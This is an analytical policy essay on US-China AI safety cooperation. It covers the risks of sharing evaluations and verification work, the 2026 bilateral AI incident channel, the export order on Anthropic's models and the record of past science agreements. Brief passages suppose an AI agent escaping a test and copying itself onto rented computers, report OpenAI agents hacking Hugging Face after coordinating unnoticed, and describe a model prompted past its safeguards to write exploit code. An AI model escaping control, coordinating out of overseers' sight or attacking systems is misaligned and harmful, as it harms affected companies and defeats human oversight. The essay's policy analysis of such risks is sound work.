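Existing rules deal poorly with these risks. Universities tell academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to ask about military links, and governments screen some investments. Those checks are mostly about who the partner is, so they give little help in deciding whether a test of chatbot bias is safer to share with the same partner than a test of hacking ability.

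### Why verification and protocols come out easier

The paper then applies the four risks to four areas of work. Verification means ways to check claims about a model, a chip or a data centre. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers, and evaluations are tests of the models themselves. The main judgments are roughly these:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings to do harm |
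|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if the check covers only facts both sides know | Possible: chip designs, data centre security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable by choosing the topic | Little, though states may push rules that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Possible, probably small | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | High for national systems, low for testing software | Backdoors and misuse of computers |
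| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Elicitation techniques could help a rival | High for hacking, low for false or biased answers | Low for shared test sets, higher for joint tests |

Protocols are the easiest area for cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. American and Chinese officials could agree on what counts as an AI incident, for instance, without either learning how the other's models work. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industry. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese organisations that promoted telecoms standards and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, but regard this as the exception in standards work.

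Rivals can cooperate more easily on verification than on evaluation because a verifier only has to confirm or refute a claim that someone has already made, while an evaluator tries to discover something. Finding out what data a company used to train its model would expose the company's methods, but checking that it used a dataset it has already named exposes much less. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used would not help anyone build a better model.

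But the paper also raises serious worries about verification. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may notice how the owner protects the building. Designing a check that runs on a chip can require detailed knowledge of the chip. A rival that helps design a check could also leave a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. The authors suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. That is a good solution for software, but it doesn't limit what an inspector sees. Their favourable rating therefore suits research on verification methods better than inspections that use them.

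Infrastructure is difficult for rivals to share because it has so many uses. A computing cluster shared for safety experiments could also train a weapon-design model, and a backdoor in shared software could affect everyone who runs it. The risk depends largely on the item, and is low for testing software such as Inspect.

### Evaluations in detail

Governments have worked together more on evaluations than on any other area, although the paper rates evaluations as harder. Common methods would let each country use the other's results. Testers with different languages would also catch different failures, as the Network found when it tested models in Swahili and Telugu.

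Testing a model doesn't improve it, so the first risk is mostly indirect. Developers like to compete on hard tests, and publishing a new one can lead them to train models that do well on it. If the test measures a safety property, such as refusing to help with fraud, that competition may be welcome.

The second risk is more serious, largely because a rival could use elicitation techniques to improve its own products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many kinds of questions, and some developers now include that line in the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

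A precise test of a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. Suppose an American team sends 500 scored questions on making pathogens more infectious to a Chinese team. If the recipients wanted a model with that skill, they could train one, score it on the questions, keep the changes that helped and try again. Without the questions, they would have to write their own to measure their progress.

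How much an evaluation exposes other secrets depends on what it tests. A realistic test of hacking may reveal which systems a government worries about. A test of whether a chatbot invents facts or treats ethnic groups differently reveals very little that is secret, so rivals could start by cooperating on tests like these.

The fourth risk depends on how closely the two sides work together. If they jointly write a set of test questions, neither needs access to the other's computers. A joint testing exercise, however, may require privileged access to the testing systems and the models, which a partner could use to compromise both.

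The evaluations category contains some of the safest projects and some of the most dangerous. One of the safer projects Bucknall and colleagues suggest is research on making tests reliable, for example by detecting when a model has already seen the questions in training. They add that governments need not avoid evaluations and infrastructure just because those are harder. The paper compares only the risks of each area and leaves the benefits for future work, so it can't settle whether a modest exchange on hacking tests might be worth more to both countries than a long document of definitions.

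### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

Narrow cooperation assumes that officials can tell safety research apart from research that makes models more capable, but the two often overlap. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves performance. A laboratory that taught it to a rival, hoping to make the rival's chatbot less harmful, would also make the chatbot more useful.

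*Safetywashing* (2024) looked for this overlap by comparing dozens of chat models' scores on common safety tests with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with capability. The title refers to presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves other things.

A correlation near 1 means that the models with the highest capability scores also tend to have the highest safety scores. If a safety test had a correlation of 0.9 with capability, a straight-line relationship with capability would account for 81% (0.9 squared) of the variance in safety scores. A developer could then expect a better safety score from building a more capable model, without doing any safety work.

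A government that chooses joint projects by their labels could approve a safety project that also advances capabilities. For example, a Chinese and an American university might agree to raise models' scores on a well-known safety test, and the quickest way to do it might be to make the models more capable.

The result does not show that the two kinds of research are inseparable, though. It comes from comparing different models, and a particular technique can still improve safety alone. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, for example, could make both weak and strong models safer without making them more capable. The correlations were high for many tests but not all, and the other tests may point to topics that rivals can safely work on. The paper also dates from 2024, when most models answered questions in a chat window. Agents that carry out long tasks may show a different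 pattern, since a more capable agent can also do more damage when it misbehaves.

The Network's first joint exercise gives a small indication of how much shared testing methods could also improve a rival's models. The American institute's reading score for Llama 3.1 was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's. If the Americans' more careful prompts explain even half of that gap, a rival who learned them would get a noticeably better model at no cost.

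Before sharing a technique, a cautious government could try it on its own model and test the model's safety and capabilities before and after. If the model went from refusing 60% of requests for help with nerve agents to refusing 95%, while its maths and coding scores stayed the same, the technique would probably do little to improve a rival's capabilities.

That check would miss one kind of benefit, which Bucknall and colleagues mention in passing. Safety research can make a system fit for use. A company might hold back a powerful agent because it sometimes deletes customers' files. A technique that fixes the fault lets the company sell the agent, or lets an army adopt it, even if no capability score changes. Whether an American official should count that as a loss depends on whether they fear Chinese accidents more than Chinese competition. Supporters of narrow cooperation mostly fear the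 accidents, while people who would hold back tend to fear the competition.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI much less than their scientists have. Their presidents first discussed it in 2023. Officials held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

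The United States and China began their current dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their mechanism for trade consultations, as the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026).

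By the end of Xi's state visit to the United States that week, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

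*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of the same agreement, which differ slightly in wording. The Chinese version describes a channel for "AI incidents", and the White House version describes one for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The administration evidently means existing AI too, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the American promise could be read as covering almost nothing that exists today. The two sides should define the term before they need the channel.

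In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use their dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American official's expectation and did not commit China to anything. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

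Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

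Bucknall and colleagues would call the military promise "coordination", meaning that each side pursues the same goal separately. Neither side has to hand over anything, so the promise needs no terms on access or ownership. It also gives neither side a way to check whether the other is keeping it.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November, and a 24 November opinion article in Caixin still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by 5 December. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. They may have another chance to meet in December, when Trump and Xi are expected at the G20 summit in Miami.

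Running the dialogue through trade officials helps because Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention, but it also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs and chips. The US-UK technology deal stalled in 2025 over a dispute partly about food rules. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's use of advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Beijing objected, but the presidents still met and discussed AI.

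### Terms for the incident channel

The two governments have published no terms on access to models, ownership of joint work or protection of shared information. Their science and technology agreement does little to fill this gap, because the 2024 revision excludes work on developing AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements don't even specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

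If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and started copying itself onto rented computers in Ohio, Chinese officials would first have to decide whether this was serious enough to report. If they reported it, the Americans would need to know which computers were affected, how to recognise the agent and how to stop it. The company would rather not explain how the agent got out, partly because that would reveal what the agent could do.

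Each side would also want to know where the information goes. Beijing might fear that Washington would pass the details to American AI companies or use them to justify sanctions. Washington would want to warn the owner of the computers at once, and probably allies such as Britain and Japan. Under the American nuclear regulator's usual rule, the recipient needs the sender's written consent before telling another country, which would be too slow if the agent were still spreading. The channel could instead let the recipient immediately pass on whatever people need to find and stop the agent, and require consent to share anything else.

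Some warnings are dangerous to share. If an American model found an unknown flaw in software used by American and Chinese hospitals, a prompt alert would help Chinese hospitals protect themselves, but it would also help Chinese military hackers attack American hospitals until the flaw was repaired. Washington would probably wait for the repair before sending the alert, so the channel would add little. A promise to use warnings only for defence would be welcome but hard to check.

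The channel could be useful even if the two sides shared no technical details. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank by accident, Chinese officials might suspect the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain that nobody had ordered the attack and that the company was shutting the agent down. Their Chinese counterparts might not believe this, but a record of honest calls about smaller incidents would help.

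Bessent's "best practices" for testing could fall under either protocols or evaluations. If the Americans explained who tests a model, how long before release and what records the testers keep, they would reveal little. The Network's July guide already covers part of this, and Chinese officials can read it for free. If the Americans explained which prompts get the best performance from a model in a hacking test, they would be sharing elicitation techniques. The two governments should agree which kind of practice they mean before the technical experts meet, because an expert eager to help could easily move from the first to the second.

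### What each side could bring

American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it remained so at least until 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues show complete data. Most American papers in the field, however, have no foreign co-author. Experts from both countries also worked on a common account of the risks, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which 30 countries, the EU and the UN produced in 2024.

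Chinese testers could check American models' safeguards in Chinese, where American testers are likely to miss things. China can also describe how its companies carry out their voluntary safety commitments. By the end of 2024, 17 companies had signed commitments drafted by a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Western companies made similar commitments at the Seoul summit, and comparing the two texts would be a simple protocol project.

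The United States has more experience testing closed models before release. CAISI could share its general methods far more easily than its findings, both with China and with allies.

American officials can test China's open-weight models freely, but Chinese officials have no comparable way to test the weights of a closed American model. Beijing could say that it has already shared a lot and ask for access in return. Washington could reply that Chinese companies released those models for their own reasons. Bessent doesn't treat the models as a favour to the United States either. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called some Chinese models "dangerous", said attackers were using them, and argued that the American lead was the best defence.

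A first joint exercise could avoid that quarrel by using a model that both sides can download. An American and a Chinese team could each run the same public tests for false and biased answers on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in English and Chinese, and then exchange their records wherever the scores differed. They would not need any company's permission or secret test questions. In 2024, the Network's members found a scoring mistake this way in a school maths test.

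## The case for holding back

A sceptic could reject even that modest exercise. American testers can already download V4-Pro and test it alone, so working with a Chinese team would mostly show the Chinese how Americans test. Similar reasoning applies to sharing test methods, results and unreleased models, and some American officials apply it to allies too.

### A lead worth protecting

The American argument begins with US companies' lead, which lets American banks and hospitals use the best models to repair their systems first. Anything that helps a rival catch up shortens the time they have to do this. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

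Officials can also release a withheld finding later, but they can't take back one that a rival has read. An official who is unsure whether to share a finding therefore has a good reason to wait, unless it is a warning that will soon be useless.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, told Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could not verify whether China was honouring a commitment on AI, unlike with the Soviet Union in the Cold War. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said.

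Sacks's point against a joint slowdown also applies to sharing whenever the recipient has to promise something. If CAISI gave a Chinese institute a hacking test on condition that China's military never saw it, CAISI would probably never learn whether the institute had complied. His point is weaker when the sender needs no promise, as when the United States described weapon locks to the Soviet Union.

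Critics in Congress add that past cooperation helped a competitor. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* reports that in June 2023 the Republican representative Elise Stefanik and other lawmakers urged the secretary of state not to renew the science and technology agreement with China. They pointed to joint farming research, including technology for analysing drone images to manage irrigation. Software that finds dry patches in a field might also help an army interpret drone images, but that possibility is not evidence that China used it for military purposes. Marco Rubio, then a senator, also opposed renewal and introduced a bill on risky research partnerships.

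The 2024 revision gave the critics part of what they wanted. It excludes critical technologies and allows proposed projects to be cancelled over a "bad faith action".

### Beijing's suspicions

Chinese officials have their own reasons to be wary. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Washington has already cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls. The account also wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States showed that safety rules work equally well on its own companies.

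A September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows why this suspicion is hard to dispel. In it, he called for a slowdown in AI development and said a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also said the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the safety proposal was part of a plan to keep China behind. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

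Disclosing a weakness could also expose China to attack. That September Chen Yixin, the head of China's spy agency, wrote an article on threats to the country's critical infrastructure that singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An American security firm had recently found AI vulnerabilities in WeChat, the messaging app that many Chinese people also use for payments. An official worried about such attacks will hesitate to send the American government a description of how a Chinese AI agent failed.

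Sharing results could also bring political pressure. If a Chinese company reported that its agent had escaped from a test, American officials could cite the report when tightening limits on chips or urging other countries not to use Chinese models. The Chinese government might therefore prefer to have the fault fixed without publicizing it.

### What companies stand to lose

A company's detailed test records can reveal how its safeguards work and what its next model will do. A developer that tells a foreign institute about a dangerous weakness also creates a record that it knew, which a court or regulator might later use against it. RUSI includes managing potential liabilities among the reasonable arguments for limiting access.

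RUSI argues that giving the US government early access can help a developer win government business and protect its position against domestic rivals. The developer gains much less by giving the British or Japanese government the same access.

### When a conversation counts as an export

Even a company that wants to share may need an export licence. The main US controls on civilian technology with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States, as well as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

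A deemed export can happen without anyone handing over a file. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, its guide for staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways. If an engineer in California shows a visiting German tester the unpublished design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to Germany, even if the tester takes no notes. The engineer's company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to Germany.

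For this purpose, the visitor's country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The separate, stricter rules for weapons count every country where the visitor has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident.

Two exemptions protect most academic work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations do not cover published information, meaning unclassified material that anyone can obtain and pass on. They also exempt the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The second exemption does not cover controlled technology that the researchers use in their work.

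Publishing AI safety research can therefore be legally easier than sharing it in confidence with a single foreign partner. An American university can study how to bypass an open model's safeguards, discuss the results with Chinese students and publish them, all without a licence. If a company offers the university confidential details of its own safeguards, and the researchers agree to keep them secret, the work may no longer count as fundamental research. The researchers probably still won't need a licence to share it with most foreign colleagues, but someone has to check whether they do.

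### The rule for model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first US export control written for model weights. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need almost four months to do that much work.

The control had large exceptions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, it did not cover open-weight models or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad.

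Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it. But the announcement did not repeal the rule, and the law firm Pillsbury says companies must judge the risk of non-compliance themselves. The non-enforcement policy was still in place in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

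The change helps allies less than it seems to. Under the old rule, a US company could have cited a written exception to send weights to the AI Security Institute in London. Officials now enforce no general control on weights, but the Commerce Department can impose a control on a particular company by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending software. Researchers at Amazon then found they could prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

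On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

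The order left Americans free to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*, such letters have typically restricted sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. This one covered all foreigners everywhere and treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department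 the power to treat remote use as an export.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the order, asking whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had skipped a required consultation with other agencies. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that letters of this kind needed no such review and that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks.

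### Who lost access

Some foreign users worked for American companies. The legal start-up Legion sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK. Security specialists at Anthropic's international partners also lost access.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had offered ENISA access in late May, but the two were still negotiating the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It is unclear how much ENISA had been able to use the model, and it may have lost an offer of access more than a working account.

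A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Britain still did not get an exemption from the order. Its government spent the weekend after the order asking for one, and the White House reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

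The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on procedures for future models. According to DW, Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

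The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Foreign institutions waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing with the government which international partners could use it. ENISA did not begin testing it until September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

### What a promise of access is worth

After June, a foreign institute should assume that any US company's promise of access lasts only as long as the US government allows it. Sending staff to California wouldn't solve this, because the order applied to foreigners there too. A good record of testing wouldn't necessarily help either, as Britain found.

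An institute could even lose its access by reporting a weakness. Kessler told Congress that CAISI is the part of the Commerce Department that assesses advanced models. If British testers told CAISI about a serious way to bypass a model's safeguards, their report might contribute to an order that ended their access. They would still have to report it, but they would have reason to settle the terms first.

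The institute could ask the Commerce Department, as well as the company, for a written commitment. There is a precedent in the 26 June letter, which exempted listed organisations and their foreign staff from the licence requirement. A similar list could name the AI Security Institute and its Japanese counterpart before any emergency. Because Lutnick kept the power to change his list at any time, the two institutes should also ask for a notice period, so that testers could at least finish an experiment.

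A contract with the company could let the institute keep its transcripts and publish its findings after losing access. An order like the one in June would then stop new tests without necessarily wasting the old ones. The company may object to leaving sensitive records abroad, so the two would need to agree on how the institute stores them.

The episode also gives other developers a reason not to disclose similar flaws. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Anthropic's best product, and Anthropic had to withdraw it within days of its launch. Washington's treatment of an American company also makes Beijing's fear that disclosure invites pressure look more reasonable.

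### What secrecy hides

The main argument against holding back is that secrecy also hides a rival's failures. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that, without information about each other's safety work, leaders in Washington and Beijing will each assume that the other is sacrificing safety to win a race. That gives both a reason to do the same. A Bloomberg column carried by The Korea Times concludes that the two governments should seek enough "visibility" to prevent this, which would not require a grand bargain or trust.

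This is a partial answer to Sacks. If the United States can't verify Chinese promises, it has more reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on them, such as test results it can try to reproduce. According to the research group Concordia AI, only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the previous year. A refusal to exchange anything would make it harder to ask about the other five. China could still show only its successes. Outsiders can test a published model, but they can't discover an accident that a company conceals.

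Some risks get worse when they are kept secret. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after coordinating for months on message boards that nobody had noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wondered what would have happened if it had not. Other companies could not look for similar activity on their own systems until they knew about the attack.

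Withholding models from allies is harder to defend than withholding them from China. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis such as an AI-driven financial crash, and weakens the evidence that governments would need to handle one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the British institute among those that tried to break Fable's safeguards before launch. One member of the House of Lords said the institute had succeeded. The minister confirmed the tests but did not address that claim. If the claim is true, the order shut out people who were finding the kind of weakness that worried Washington.

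It is also doubtful that the June order protected much. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Lutnick may have feared that a similar trick would unlock something much worse. A temporary shutdown would have been a defensible precaution, but the same fear would justify stopping Americans as well, since a criminal in Ohio could use the same trick.

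The case for holding back is weakest for research that is already public. According to Concordia AI, Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. American officials can read those papers without offering China anything in return. The case is much stronger for unrepaired flaws and for elicitation techniques that would improve a rival's products.

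## Whether access and intellectual property terms are kept in practice

David Sacks says the United States can neither trust China on AI nor verify its promises. The two governments have promised each other little on AI so far, but they have made written promises about scientific research since 1979, and there is a record of how well they have kept them.

Supporters of cooperation rely heavily on the written terms of agreements. In the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Applauds the Extension of the Science and Technology Agreement* (2024), the head of a group of more than 270 American companies welcomed the renewed agreement's "robust intellectual property protection" and its terms on data and researchers' security. Sceptics expect a partner to break such terms once it has a strong reason to. In an April letter to the State Department, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that China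 frequently uses cooperation agreements to gain access to foreign technology and then steal it.

To show that China broke a promise, a critic needs a term that covered the conduct and evidence that China acted against it. Several of the best-known complaints lack one of these. This is only weak evidence that China keeps its promises, since vague terms are easy to keep.

### What the cooperation produced

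The clearest gains are in health. Besides the birth-defect study and the work on flu surveillance, CSIS credits the cooperation with helping to prevent China from becoming a hotspot for HIV/AIDS. In 2015, Chinese scientists also overtook the British as American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors.

Americans took part in a long study of Chinese families, which they could not have done without China's continuing consent. This is good evidence that access worked for decades in some fields. It is weaker evidence about the ownership terms, because both governments wanted doctors to use the findings and so had little reason to dispute who owned them.

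The number of joint papers has dropped since the two governments agreed on their detailed intellectual property annex in 2018, which suggests that better terms do not necessarily bring more cooperation. CSIS links the drop to worsening relations and to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that investigated suspected technology theft. Chinese scientists' work with European partners kept growing over the same period. American scientists were probably more worried about being investigated than about who would own a patent.

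### Access that stopped

The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that China has withheld flu strains that the United States needed for its vaccines, but doesn't name the strains or give a date. It also says that in 2019 China cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The House committee's letter repeats both points but cites only the Congressional Research Service.

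It is hard to say whether either was a breach. The access clause requires only "best efforts" and applies only to joint activities under the agreement. American funding alone would not bring the Wuhan research under the agreement, and the Congressional Research Service doesn't say whether anything else did. Even if the clause applied, Chinese officials could have cited a domestic rule that stopped them from granting access.

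A lawyer might therefore find no violation, but American health officials still lost access to the work, and the United States got no remedy under the agreement. The sceptics are largely right on this point, because a best-efforts clause gives a visitor little protection once the host wants to end access.

Allied governments can also block access, as the White House did to Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026. Weak access terms are a problem with any partner, although a friendly government may be quicker to reverse its decision.

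### What 400 patents can prove

The most quoted evidence against the agreement is that US patent officials in 2017 tied more than 400 Chinese patents to joint projects. In May 2024 the Congressional Research Service (2024) wrote that China had commercialised them "without U.S. benefit". By December it had changed the wording to "without U.S. commercial benefit". This is a much narrower claim, because American scientists may have learned a lot from a project even if no American company sold anything. The House committee cited the December version in 2026 but wrote that there had been "no corresponding benefit to the United States".

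If the count is right, Chinese participants got something worth selling out of the joint work, but they may have been entitled to it. The count would include a valve that a Chinese engineer invented on a joint project without American help, which the engineer may patent and sell in China. It would also include a valve that an American colleague helped to invent, but that the Chinese engineer patented without naming the colleague. In that case, the American side would have a strong complaint.

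The Congressional Research Service doesn't cite a source for the count. It doesn't explain what "tied to" means, or say how many patents Americans got from the same projects or whether anyone was refused a licence. A reader would also need these details to judge the figure.

The true number could also be higher. Mark Cohen, the lawyer who writes China IPR, complains that China's patent office permits anonymous filings, which make it easier to patent someone else's trade secret. Officials who searched for the names of known project members would miss anonymous filings.

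### The Clean Energy Research Center

The Clean Energy Research Center offers better evidence, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked participants how the centre's terms worked. According to GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), each government paid its own researchers. The US Department of Energy committed $47.5 million up to 2015, and American partners' contributions roughly doubled the US total. The centre ran more than 80 projects on clean coal, clean vehicles and energy-efficient buildings.

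No project could start until the members working in its field had agreed on a technology management plan. In clean coal, West Virginia University led the American team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology led the Chinese one. Their plan dates from 19 August 2011, and both governments endorsed it five weeks later, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* (2011). The endorsement was meant to make the plans legally enforceable, according to the *Intellectual Property* page on CERC's website.

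The plans required members to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences for inventions from joint projects. A non-exclusive licence lets the owner license the same invention to others. In one case, a Chinese company wanted to be the only licensee of an American participant's technology, but the American participant wanted to sell licences to other Chinese companies too. The American participant told GAO that the plan helped it get the deal it wanted without a quarrel.

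Eight of the 12 American organisations that discussed intellectual property with GAO found the plan helpful. The others said it had made no difference or that they had not had a chance to test it. Two years earlier, Lewis (2014) found in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* that many participants felt reassured by the plan, but few had tested whether anyone could enforce it. Lewis also found that very little of the centre's new intellectual property came from work involving both Americans and Chinese.

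GAO found that American participants shared background property (intellectual property they already owned) with Chinese organisations in only 3 of the 80-odd projects. Several companies considered it risky to share with any potential competitor. Three also had concerns specific to China, such as whether its courts would protect them. Two companies in the vehicles programme said they would not share background property in any joint research.

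A company that keeps its best technology out of a joint project can't lose it through that project, so the absence of serious complaints is weak evidence that Chinese partners were honest. According to the Congressional Research Service, some American firms still thought the centre had helped Chinese competitors, particularly in electric vehicles.

By the end of 2015 the centre had launched 15 products and recorded 26 patent applications. It had set no targets for its main measures, so nobody could say whether that was a good result. GAO later reported that the centre had set targets by February 2020, when its second five-year phase was nearly over. The 26 applications also make the figure of 400 patents harder to interpret. If the 26 include the Chinese applications, one of the largest joint programmes accounts for only a small part of the 400, and the rest came from elsewhere or were counted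 under a loose definition of "tied to".

The partners did exchange measurements. Testing a battery can take years because it has to be discharged repeatedly under different conditions. Some American and Chinese members saved months by sharing their test data. The coal researchers used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that it could cost significantly less than first estimated. Neither exchange required a company to explain how to build its product.

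### Why a ministry's promise can give way

Some terms were in doubt from the start because they conflicted with China's former rules on technology imports, under which whoever made an improvement owned it. GAO reported in July 2016 that the US Patent and Trademark Office had noticed the potential conflict and was discussing it with other agencies. The Department of Energy replied that it had considered the differences between the two legal systems when it drafted the centre's terms. American negotiators had therefore been warned of the potential conflict at least two years before they signed the 2018 annex.

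According to Cohen, the annex avoided the import rules by urging the two sides to negotiate ownership of joint inventions and by letting a researcher's rights depend on whether they were a visitor or an employee. The passage that the USC US-China Institute quotes also requires each government to secure the other side's rights through contracts "or other legal means" with its own participants.

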